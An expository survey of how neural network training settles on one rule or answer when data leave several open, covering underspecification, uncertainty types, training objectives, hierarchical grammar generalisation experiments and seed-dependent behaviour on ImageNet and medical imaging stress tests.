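# When training settles on one solution: deep learning on ambiguous and hierarchically structured tasks

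## What counts as a solution, and how a task can leave several open

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until the function does well at a task. These numbers are the network's weights, and training ends with one setting of them. But the task often allows more than one solution. Two different rules may fit every training example, or one input may have several correct answers, and a training run will usually settle on one rule or one answer. Whether this harms generalisation, which is performance on inputs not used in training, depends a good deal on what the run has settled on.

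Discussions of the problem tend to conflate three claims. The first is that training picks a single rule when several fit the data. If a sorting machine learns from photographs in which every ripe fruit is red and round and every unripe fruit is green and oblong, rules about colour and shape both fit, and the network may learn either. The second is that training reduces several correct answers to one. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a network that learned from drivers who did both may only ever go left. The third is that a fixed solution fails when the context calls for a different one, as when roadworks close the left-hand side. These claims can hold separately. The car that always goes left has lost an answer, but the loss does no harm on an open road, and the colour rule may be just what the orchard owner wanted.

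The loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs on the training examples get worse. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, at each step calculating which way to change each weight to reduce it and moving the weights slightly that way. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and both are fixed by a number called the random seed, so two runs on the same data with different seeds can end at different weights. An in-distribution test uses fresh examples from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source. For the sorting machine, more photographs of red round fruit and green oblong fruit would make an in-distribution test. Finding out whether the machine sorts by colour or by shape would require photographs of red oblong fruit, which the training source never supplies.

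### Weights, rules and answers

"Solution" can mean a setting of the weights, the rule those weights compute, or the answer the rule gives to one input. Many settings of the weights compute the same rule. For example, in a two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones, multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the second layer's by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. A rule can also assign probabilities to several answers, such as 50 per cent to left and 50 per cent to right, so a training run can settle on one rule without dropping either answer.

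Here, a narrow solution is one that covers few of the rules or answers that would work. The literature also calls a minimum of the loss narrow, or sharp, if small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly, and flat if they do not. A network at a flat minimum can still be narrow in the first sense, for example if it has learned only the colour rule. A conjecture that goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997 holds that flat minima generalise better. However, as *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) recounts, the rescaling trick can change the usual measures of sharpness at will without changing the predictions. Even measures immune to rescaling do not support the conjecture as a general law. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that they are poor indicators of generalisation in modern settings,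 although the correlation is clearly positive in some restricted ones.

### Rules that a held-out test cannot tell apart

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the choice between rules its standard formal treatment. Let $P$ be the distribution that supplies the training examples, each a pair of an input $X$ and a label $Y$, and let $\ell$ be the loss on one example. The risk of a predictor $f$ is its average loss on that distribution:

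$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

A training pipeline searches for a predictor with low risk and then tests it on a held-out set of examples from $P$. $\mathcal{F}^*$ is the set of predictors with near-optimal risk that the pipeline could return, and the pipeline is underspecified if this set has many members. D'Amour and colleagues set no cut-off for "near-optimal", but work on the closely related Rashomon set does. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) includes every model in the class whose risk on the data is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best model's, whether or not a training run would reach it.

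Held-out testing cannot distinguish between the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$, even with a bigger test set, because it estimates $R_P(f)$, which is nearly the same for all of them by definition. On inputs from $P$, their error rates limit how often they can disagree. If two classifiers each err on 5 per cent of these inputs, they can disagree on at most 10 per cent, since at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. Outside $P$ there is no such limit. For example, the colour rule and the shape rule both have zero risk in the orchard, but they disagree on every red oblong fruit. D'Amour and colleagues found that predictors with matching held-out scores behaved very differently in practical applications.

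D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where the best predictor on $P$ has to use a feature that will mislead it later. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous. The ink carried real information about the label, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse on held-out images. Structural failure should produce the same defect in every run, whereas an underspecified pipeline can produce a different defect with each seed. Differences between seeds are therefore good evidence that the task left several rules open, but agreement between seeds does not show that it left only one. Trained networks tend to adopt the simpler of the rules that fit (simplicity bias), so every seed may favor the same rule even when others were available.

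### Two kinds of uncertainty

The orchard and the road also differ in whether more data would remove the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data there is, because the input itself allows several answers. If half of all drivers in front of the obstacle go left, about half will still go left in a million more recordings. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which rule is right, such as the sorting machine's uncertainty about a red oblong fruit, and more or better data would remove it.

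The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one chooses to measure. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, the textbook case of pure chance, which someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that an extra input feature can reduce the aleatoric part. If the recordings included each driver's next turning, the split between left and right might largely disappear.

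The word "better" matters in the definition of epistemic uncertainty, because textbooks often say only that more data reduces it. More photographs from the same orchard will never show whether the label depends on colour or shape, but one labelled red oblong fruit would. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a result of this form by constructing a non-aleatoric uncertainty of $\log 2$, the amount in a fair coin toss. No amount of data from the deployment distribution reduces this uncertainty, but a single observation from another source removes it.

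*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) points out that formal definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict when two plausible rules remain and each predicts the opposite answer with certainty. A definition that measures disagreement between the rules puts epistemic uncertainty at its maximum, while one that counts the remaining rules puts it near zero. For ambiguous training data, disagreement is the useful measure, because two remaining rules are enough to get the fruit wrong.

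### What hierarchy adds

In a hierarchically structured task, larger units contain smaller ones, as when one clause of a sentence sits inside another. In "the keys that the man lost are old", the verb "are" goes with "keys", although "man" is closer. A rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun before it fails here, but on "the keys are old" it gives the same result as the hierarchical rule, which follows the nesting. Training data made only of simple sentences therefore fit both rules. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) used one test set as ambiguous as the training data and another that only the hierarchical rule fits.

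Images have a hierarchical structure because objects have parts, and those parts have parts. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a leopard, which can be broken down into features at successive levels. It describes a generative model, meant to mimic both images and language, in which symbols at one level expand by rules into symbols at the level below. A system that must mark out "the object" in a photograph of the leopard could reasonably return the whole animal, its head or one ear.

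Categories give a clearer case, since a specific category lies inside a general one. In *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a model that replies "conifer" to a picture labeled "Norway spruce". The reply is correct, but a test that requires the exact label would count it as an error. They instead place both names on a tree of categories and compare the paths down from the root. Hierarchical precision is the share of the predicted path that also lies on the true path, so it falls when the answer contains something false. Hierarchical recall is the share of the true path that the prediction covers, so it falls when the answer is vague. For a picture of a train, the answer "mode of transport" gets a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.75.

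A label hierarchy therefore allows several correct answers, since a label four levels down comes with a true but vaguer answer at each level above it. These answers are not equally useful. Naming the root always has perfect precision but conveys no information. The question often determines which level is right. A botanist who asks for the species wants "Norway spruce", while a child who asks what sort of tree it is may want "conifer", so a network that always answers at one level will answer one of them poorly. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found that larger commercial models adjusted better than smaller public ones to prompts that asked for more or less specific answers.

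### What the objective does with two right answers

How a network handles ambiguous data depends on the objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. In the road example, the obstacle is straight ahead at 0, and half of the recorded drivers steer left (−1) while half steer right (+1). The table shows how three ways of driving score under three common objectives, with a reward of 1 for missing the obstacle and 0 for hitting it.

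| Objective | Always left | Straight ahead | Half left, half right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (lower is better) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | infinite | infinite | 0.69 |
| Expected reward (higher is better) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Squared error prefers the crash. A network that outputs one steering value $\hat{y}$ has an average loss of

$$\tfrac12(\hat{y}+1)^2 + \tfrac12(\hat{y}-1)^2 = \hat{y}^2 + 1$$

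which is smallest at $\hat{y}=0$. Steering left every time costs twice as much. This is not a quirk of the numbers: squared error always pulls the output towards the average of the recorded answers, and an average of correct answers need not be correct. *RoCUS* (2020), a paper on understanding robot controllers, describes the same collision and rejects squared error for its navigation controller because of it.

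With cross-entropy, the network outputs probabilities, and its loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the driver did. If $q$ is the probability of left, the average loss is $-\tfrac12\log q-\tfrac12\log(1-q)$. The minimum is at $q=\tfrac12$, where the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. A network that put 90 per cent on left would have a loss of about 1.20, and one that was certain of left would have an infinite loss because some drivers went right. Minimising cross-entropy therefore preserves both answers, but only if the output can represent two separate choices. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that a network restricted to a single bell curve over actions returns to the mean even when it maximises the likelihood of the data, which is the same criterion as cross-entropy.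 Bishop's mixture density network, which *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) adopts, avoids this by outputting a weighted sum of several curves.

The practical importance of this is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. Datres and colleagues trained policies, rules that map what a robot observes to what it does, on four simulated navigation tasks with several valid routes. The policy trained by regression, which outputs a single action, followed the invalid average route on all four and never succeeded. It also never succeeded on a real task in which a surgical robot could grasp tissue in two ways, because it averaged the two. A different policy, which had collapsed to one of the two grasps, still succeeded on that task 85 per cent of the time.

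The usual robot benchmarks contain few situations with several solutions. Datres and colleagues estimated between 1.0 and 1.2 distinct courses of action per situation in five of them. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared regression with policies that model a whole distribution of actions on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both, and found a gap of more than 5 per cent on only a handful of tasks. They also replaced the sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, which should fail badly if the samples fall into separate groups. Success on Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block that others had taken to have several solutions, fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. This is decent evidence that regression is harmless on those benchmarks, but little evidence about tasks like the tissue grasp. A task can also need several answers only briefly.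 Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, observe that a robot has a real choice at a junction and none at a narrow gate, and built a policy that adds randomness mainly where choices arise. In real-world tests it took 83 per cent less time to compute an action than a policy that starts from full noise every time.

Expected reward differs again, because it favours neither keeping both answers nor dropping one. If the car goes left with probability $q$ and right otherwise, its expected reward is $q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot 1=1$, whatever $q$ is. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that whenever an automatic check marks outputs only as right or wrong, a model that repeats one correct output scores the same as a model that spreads its outputs over all the correct ones.

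The path of training may then decide what the objective leaves open. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the odds move under idealised gradient ascent on expected reward:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_{L}}{p_{R}} = p_{L}a_{L} - p_{R}a_{R}$$

Here $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities of left and right, and each $a$ is the advantage, the reward for that choice minus the current average reward. Suppose the car still crashes with probability $c$. The average reward is $1-c$, so both advantages equal $c$, and the right-hand side becomes $c\,(p_L-p_R)$. Even a small lead for one side therefore grows, although the two sides are equally good. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is unavoidable even with equal rewards, but their equation supports this only while some worse outcome still has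 some probability. The lead grows more slowly as crashes become rare, and it stops growing if the car never crashes.

Training objectives often include a penalty that breaks the tie. It penalises moving away from the model as it was before this stage of training, in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Dymetman shows that, among policies that are always correct, the penalty is smallest for the one that keeps the earlier model's relative odds. In the ideal case where the network can represent any distribution, a model that began at 50/50 would stay there, and one that began with 90 per cent left and 10 per cent right would keep that imbalance.

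## One grammar task that two rules fit

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "don't") to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network that trains only on sentences like this could learn either of two rules, because both would move "does" here. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it appears.

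The two rules produce different questions when another clause interrupts the main clause. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions include no sentences of this kind, and the out-of-distribution test consists entirely of them. A network that follows the linear rule scores 100 per cent in distribution and 0 per cent out of distribution, so the out-of-distribution score shows which rule the network learned. Few real tasks allow such a clear test of the claim that training settles on one rule when several fit.

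The task comes from a debate about how children learn grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear the questions that would rule out the linear rule but learn the hierarchical one anyway, so they must have an inborn preference for rules based on structure. Other linguists have disputed that children rarely hear such questions. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) gave the task its modern form to test whether networks without such a preference built in would also learn the hierarchical rule.

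Their training set also contained a second exercise, copying statements. These included interrupted statements like the one about the singing unicorn, because a network that had never met such a sentence could reasonably treat it as impossible. So although the questions fit both rules, the copied statements may contain hints about which rule is right.

### Changing verdicts

McCoy and colleagues began with recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary of it. They trained six designs on two versions of the language, with 100 random starts for each combination, or 1,200 networks in all. They scored only the first word of each question, because even the best design got the whole question right only about 13 per cent of the time. One design, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with attention, strongly favoured the main auxiliary. Attention gives a network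 access to its earlier steps as well as its final summary. The random start also mattered a lot. Most networks of another design nearly always moved the first auxiliary, but one followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly.

Two years later, in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, the same team (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) added tense reinflection, in which the network puts a past-tense sentence into the present. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with the subject and gives "swims", while the linear rule uses the nearest noun and gives "swim". Every network that read word by word chose the linear rule, including those that had preferred the hierarchical rule for questions, so their earlier preference looks like a quirk of the question task. Only a tree-shaped network, which combined words in the order given by a correct grammatical analysis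 (a parse), followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. The table gives the median share of test sentences on which each network followed the hierarchical rule.

| Network | Correct parse supplied | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | No | 1% | 4% |
| Word by word | Yes, as brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped | No, a uniform tree instead | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-shaped | Yes | 99% | 94% |

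Neither the tree shape nor the parse alone was enough. The word-by-word networks could learn the hierarchical rule well when the training data clearly supported it, but they tended to learn the other rule when the data was ambiguous.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, at first looked worse. They use attention to relate the words of a sentence directly, without keeping a running summary. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, reported a median first-word accuracy of 0.03 per cent on questions, with almost no variation across 10 seeds. The agreement between seeds was misleading, because later transformers learned the other rule from the same kind of data.

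Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attributed the earlier result to stopping training too soon. Researchers commonly stop when accuracy on held-out in-distribution examples no longer improves. Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps and found that out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising long after in-distribution accuracy had levelled off. Mean out-of-distribution accuracy across 10 seeds reached 80 per cent, compared with less than 20 per cent in earlier work, and several seeds came close to perfect. They called this structural grokking, after "grokking", a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training examples. Most seeds generalised at intermediate depths, but very shallow and very deep networks did so rarely or never.

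Longer training is only part of the explanation. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks, and only language modelling, which trains the network to predict every word from the words before it, consistently led to hierarchical generalisation. The sequence-to-sequence objective that Petty and Frank used counts errors only in the output question, and networks trained with it still failed on questions after 300,000 steps. A recurrent network also switched to the hierarchical rule when trained on language modelling instead, which suggests that both the objective and the architecture contributed to the first negative results. But even with language modelling, accuracy on questions averaged about 75 per cent over five seeds, with some seeds at 100 per cent and others well below.

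### Two rules in one network

A network can contain a rule that its outputs do not follow. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* looked for such rules by pruning, which meant switching off some of a trained network's attention heads without altering any other weights. After 15,000 training steps, one network got 30 per cent of the out-of-distribution questions right. A subset of its heads that followed the hierarchical rule got 100 per cent right, and a subset that followed the linear rule got 0 per cent while remaining perfect in distribution. The linear subset became detectable after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5 per cent. Both were present for most of the remaining training.

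The pruning itself probably did not teach the hierarchical rule. Although the search for the hierarchical subset used 100 examples from the out-of-distribution set, the same search on untrained networks found nothing. Both subsets seem to persist because the data is ambiguous. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a linear subset, even after trying 128 settings of the search. But the idea of two competing subsets does not fit every network. In networks with one attention head per layer, the search usually found neither subset, although the whole network averaged about 70 per cent.

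So the claim that training picks one rule has to be about outputs. One setting of the weights can hold both rules, and a change that leaves most of those weights alone can bring out either of them. (Choosing between rules by putting examples in the prompt is a different mechanism.)

Why would the hierarchical rule win at all, when "move the first auxiliary" sounds simpler? *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* answers with a calculation over grammars. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a grammar $G$ given data $D$ is

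$$p(G\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid G)\,p(G)$$

where $p(D\mid G)$ measures how well the grammar fits the data and $p(G)$ is higher for simpler grammars. A language model has to account for every word, and a grammar with nested phrases can often do that more compactly than one that treats each dependency between words separately. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar had the higher posterior, and they failed to in a case where the linear grammar had it. This is a correlation over a few small datasets. It also leaves two facts unexplained, as Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, point out: networks learn the linear rule first, and seeds trained on the same data end up with different rules.

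### The sentences that tip the balance

Qin and colleagues looked for the answer in the copied statements. They trained six-layer transformers, keeping the training questions and the 50 seeds the same in every condition, and varied the share of centre-embedded versus right-branching statements. In centre-embedded statements one clause interrupts another, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", while in right-branching statements the extra clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

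Every network scored 100 per cent in distribution. When the copied statements were all right-branching, or when there was no copying exercise, no network learned the hierarchical rule in any of the 50 seeds. When the copied statements were all centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues attribute this to what a network needs to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, the verb closely follows its subject, so statistics about neighbouring words are mostly sufficient. A centre-embedded clause can vary in length and has its own subject and verb, but a network that tracks the nesting can handle all of these sentences in the same way.

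This may also be part of why the objective matters, since language modelling, unlike the sequence-to-sequence objective, counts errors in the statement itself. But it can't be the whole reason, because on two other tasks, forming German questions and turning active sentences into passive ones, a variant that counted only output errors did as well as language modelling in some settings.

Qin and colleagues found a similar result, without any copying, on the reinflection task, which they call tense inflection. The ambiguous examples in this task can themselves include centre-embedded sentences, as long as the subject and the noun nearest the verb are both singular or both plural, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here". When 5 per cent of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most seeds did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences. As the share rose to 50 per cent,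 most seeds succeeded on both kinds of sentence. Clauses like "that unlock the cabinet", where the keys do the unlocking, pushed networks towards the hierarchical rule more strongly than clauses like "that the bear uses".

The training questions fit both rules equally well, but the other sentences in the training data favour one, and a modest change in those sentences can reverse which rule the model learns. The outcome therefore does not show that transformers have a fixed preference for one rule.

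### Runs that settle and runs that swing

Some runs never settled on either rule. Their in-distribution accuracy stayed at 100 per cent while their out-of-distribution accuracy rose and fell by large amounts, in some cases until the end of training. Qin and colleagues measured this with total variation, the average change in out-of-distribution accuracy between successive checks:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\mathrm{Acc}_t-\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

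Here $T$ is the set of checks, one every 2,000 steps, or 150 over a full run. A run that climbs once from 0 to 100 per cent and stays there has a total variation of 100/150, or about 0.67 percentage points. A run that jumps between 40 and 60 per cent at every check has a total variation of about 20. A single late switch to the hierarchical rule therefore adds little to the measure, while repeated fluctuation adds a lot.

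Qin and colleagues then trained networks on five mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching statements. In all five, every stable run ended at either 100 or 0 per cent, and the less stable a run was, the less consistently the final network applied one rule. When one type of statement dominated, most runs settled on the rule associated with it. When the mixture was more even, more runs were unstable, and those that settled could settle on either rule.

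Replacing 1 per cent of an all-centre-embedded training set with right-branching statements made hierarchical generalisation much less likely. Networks trained on 99 per cent right-branching statements reliably learned the linear rule, but removing the remaining 1 per cent of centre-embedded statements brought accuracy to about 25 per cent. Guessing among the four auxiliaries would give the same accuracy, so these networks had learned neither rule. Networks apparently need to see a few complicated sentences in training before they apply the linear rule to complicated sentences in general.

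Variety mattered as well as the mixture. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct syntax trees among the copied statements, treating two sentences as the same tree if swapping words turns one into the other. They also recorded how many of the 50 seeds had committed to a rule, meaning that they scored above 95 or below 5 per cent out of distribution. With centre-embedded statements, there were three regimes:

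| Distinct syntax trees | Training | What the networks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable | No general rule: they memorised sentence patterns |
| About 5 to 20 | Unstable | Accuracy swung, and seeds disagreed |
| At least 50 | Stable | The hierarchical rule |

The memorising networks used the hierarchical rule on sentence structures from the copying exercise and on similar ones, but guessed on dissimilar ones. The same pattern appeared when the training data favoured the linear rule, except that high variety then led networks to settle on the linear rule. Stability alone therefore does not prove that a network has learned a general rule, since networks that memorise are stable too.

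The networks that generalised best on this task had settled fully on the hierarchical rule, contrary to the usual worry that settling on one solution harms generalisation. Networks that used both rules were erratic. Only the hierarchical question counts as correct on the test, so any use of the linear rule lowers accuracy. A network that settles on the linear rule is just as stable, but it gets every test question wrong. The harm in this task comes from settling on the wrong rule, which neither in-distribution accuracy nor stability reveals.

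Commitment also changes the risk of relying on a single run. If half of all runs commit to each rule, their average accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as if every network applied the hierarchical rule to a random half of the sentences. But someone who trains only one network will get an accuracy of either 100 per cent or 0.

### Two clusters across seeds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar splits in other tasks and at other model sizes. Three of the five authors, including Tian Qin, also wrote *Sometimes I am a Tree*, so the grammar experiments extend that work more than they independently check it. These experiments used 80 seeds per setting and 600,000 training steps. When centre-embedded sentences made up 10 per cent of the data that could favour either rule, mean accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent, but the seeds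 fell into two groups, one at 0 per cent and the other between 80 and 100. Some seeds still ended at 0 per cent when all of those sentences were centre-embedded.

Model size also changed the pattern. With the share at 90 per cent, three-layer networks clustered around 70 per cent accuracy and few reached 100. Most six-layer networks reached 100 per cent, but some fell to 0. The larger networks were better on average because more of them settled on a rule, and it was usually the right one. Those that settled on the wrong rule did worse than the small networks.

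A scoring rule can exaggerate such splits. First-word accuracy gives full credit to a network that puts 51 per cent probability on the right auxiliary and none to one that puts 49 per cent on it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) avoids this cut-off by reporting the average probability on the main auxiliary. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis with the negative logarithm of the probability, which also has no cut-off, and a statistical test still rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster.

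Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size with 200 random seeds, and at many sizes the networks split into a group that could do the longer additions and a group that mostly could not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, except for a sudden increase between two and three layers. They take three layers to be the minimum depth the task requires. They argue that some apparently sudden gains in ability between one model size and the next come from comparing single runs. If the smaller model's run happens to fail and the larger model's run succeeds, the ability seems to appear all at once, although the chance of success has risen only a little.

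Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so to test real language models, Zhao and colleagues reset the final attention layer and the output layer of pretrained Qwen2.5 models to random values. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, they ran 80 resets per mixture. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10 per cent, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20 per cent, every run scored around 25 per cent or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already did so with 10 per cent, although the appendix gives only 20 runs per mixture for it.

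The Qwen2.5 result supports the idea that results from different seeds can cluster in larger models, but it provides little evidence about ambiguous data. The runs near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, rather than adopting a rival rule that fitted the training questions, and a held-out test from the same source was enough to reveal the failure. The grammar networks at 0 per cent had passed that kind of test perfectly, so they are a better analogy for the seed differences that researchers have found in pipelines built for practical use.

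### Beyond a 72-word language

All the grammar results above come from sentences generated by a short list of rules, with a vocabulary of about 70 words. The transformers were also small, and a typical six-layer one had roughly 18 million parameters. Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to larger models or to training on many tasks, and Murty and colleagues note that they did not test natural text. The usual score is also generous. Among the networks that McCoy and colleagues trained in 2020, only the tree-shaped one with correct parses often produced the whole question correctly, on 69 per cent of test sentences. The others scored close to zero, even those that usually chose the right first word.

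DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, got better results on whole questions by adding a stack to the networks. A stack is a memory that releases the last item stored first, which suits nested clauses because the innermost clause has to close first. Without parses or pretraining, one of these networks produced the whole question correctly 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with a typical 0 per cent in earlier work. The best design was a transformer whose stack tracked many possible parses of a sentence at once. A network can therefore settle on one rule while keeping several readings of a sentence open, and keeping them open seems to have helped in this architecture.

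Types of training data also seem to interfere with each other outside grammar. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained small transformers on two rules for continuing a number sequence and varied how many examples of each they saw. A small amount of data from the second rule could stop a network from generalising on the first, while a large amount could help it generalise when it had too few examples of the first. This resembles the unstable middle range in the grammar experiments, but the results are averages over four seeds, which are too few to show whether runs fall into two groups.

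The closest test on natural text gives a weaker result than experiments with synthetic grammars would suggest. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with the architecture of GPT-2-small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text in two stages. The first stage used English, German, Russian or Japanese text, with or without sentences that support the hierarchical rule for matching verbs to subjects. The second used English text with such sentences filtered out. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a grammatical English sentence than to an almost identical ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

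When both stages were in English, the supporting sentences raised accuracy on the main benchmark from 56.0 to 61.5 per cent. The gain was 1.7 points when the first stage was in German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. On a smaller benchmark of naturally occurring sentences, German training with the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. These figures are averages over seeds, so they would hide any split between runs, and the filter may have missed some cues in real text. When Yamaguchi and colleagues kept both stages in English but gave every word a different numerical code in the second, the benefit disappeared. Whatever the models learned about hierarchy in the first stage seems to have depended on the particular words they learned it from.

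## Networks with equal test scores that behave differently in use

In the grammar experiments, researchers chose training sentences to fit two rules. Nobody designs hospital records or photograph collections that way, so such ambiguity might be rare in practice. D'Amour and colleagues looked for it in pipelines built for real applications, including two for medical imaging. To test the claim that training picks one rule when several fit the data, they checked whether networks with nearly equal held-out scores had learned rules that differ in ways a user would care about.

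They introduce the problem with a standard model of an epidemic, which has two unknown numbers. One is the transmission rate $\beta$, the number of people that one infected person infects per day when everyone else is susceptible. The other is $D$, the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate

$$r=\beta-\frac{1}{D}$$

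so early case counts reveal $r$ but not $\beta$ or $D$. Suppose that $r$ is 0.25 per day. Values of $\beta=0.5$ and $D=4$ fit, and so do $\beta=0.35$ and $D=10$. But under the first pair about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and under the second about 36 per cent. Gradient descent returns one pair or another depending on the value of $D$ it starts from. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, forecasts that fitted the early data equally well differed by orders of magnitude at the peak. Epidemiologists deal with this by adding outside evidence, such as data on how long patients stay infectious.

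### Retraining and stress tests

Nobody can work out by hand which settings of a deep network fit the data equally well, so D'Amour and colleagues trained each pipeline several times, changing only details that should not matter, usually the random seed. They confirmed that the held-out scores were close, then ran stress tests, which check for a specific behaviour that the application needs. A stress test may compare accuracy across groups of patients, use data from a new source, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes.

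The researchers required more than a wide spread of stress-test scores. They also checked whether held-out scores predicted stress-test scores, because a developer could then simply keep the network with the best held-out score. They also looked for signs that the networks differed systematically, since random errors on a small test set also produce some spread.

For image classification they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common baseline, from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned 30 copies of it on ImageNet. The stress tests used corrupted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation between networks, both in per cent.

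| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the held-out set, and held-out accuracy barely predicted which copy would do best on corrupted images. The spread on ObjectNet was much smaller, but still larger than random errors would explain. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16 per cent of the ImageNet test images and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images. Some of that increase is expected, because less accurate networks have more chances to disagree.

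The table also shows that the seed explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, while the copies differed from one another by only a few points. The shared drop could be a structural failure or a bias common to every seed, since the ImageNet test does not measure how well a network copes with pixelation. D'Amour and colleagues say that their method underestimates underspecification, because they mostly varied the seed and left other arbitrary choices, such as the optimisation algorithm, unchanged.

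### Clinics and hospital records

The first medical pipeline detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 10 copies and tested them on images from a type of camera not in the training data. Performance varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. The difference was larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.007), although there were only 287 images from the new camera. For two of the copies, the predicted probabilities matched the true frequency of disease about equally well on the four familiar cameras, but how well they matched differed clearly between the two on the new camera.

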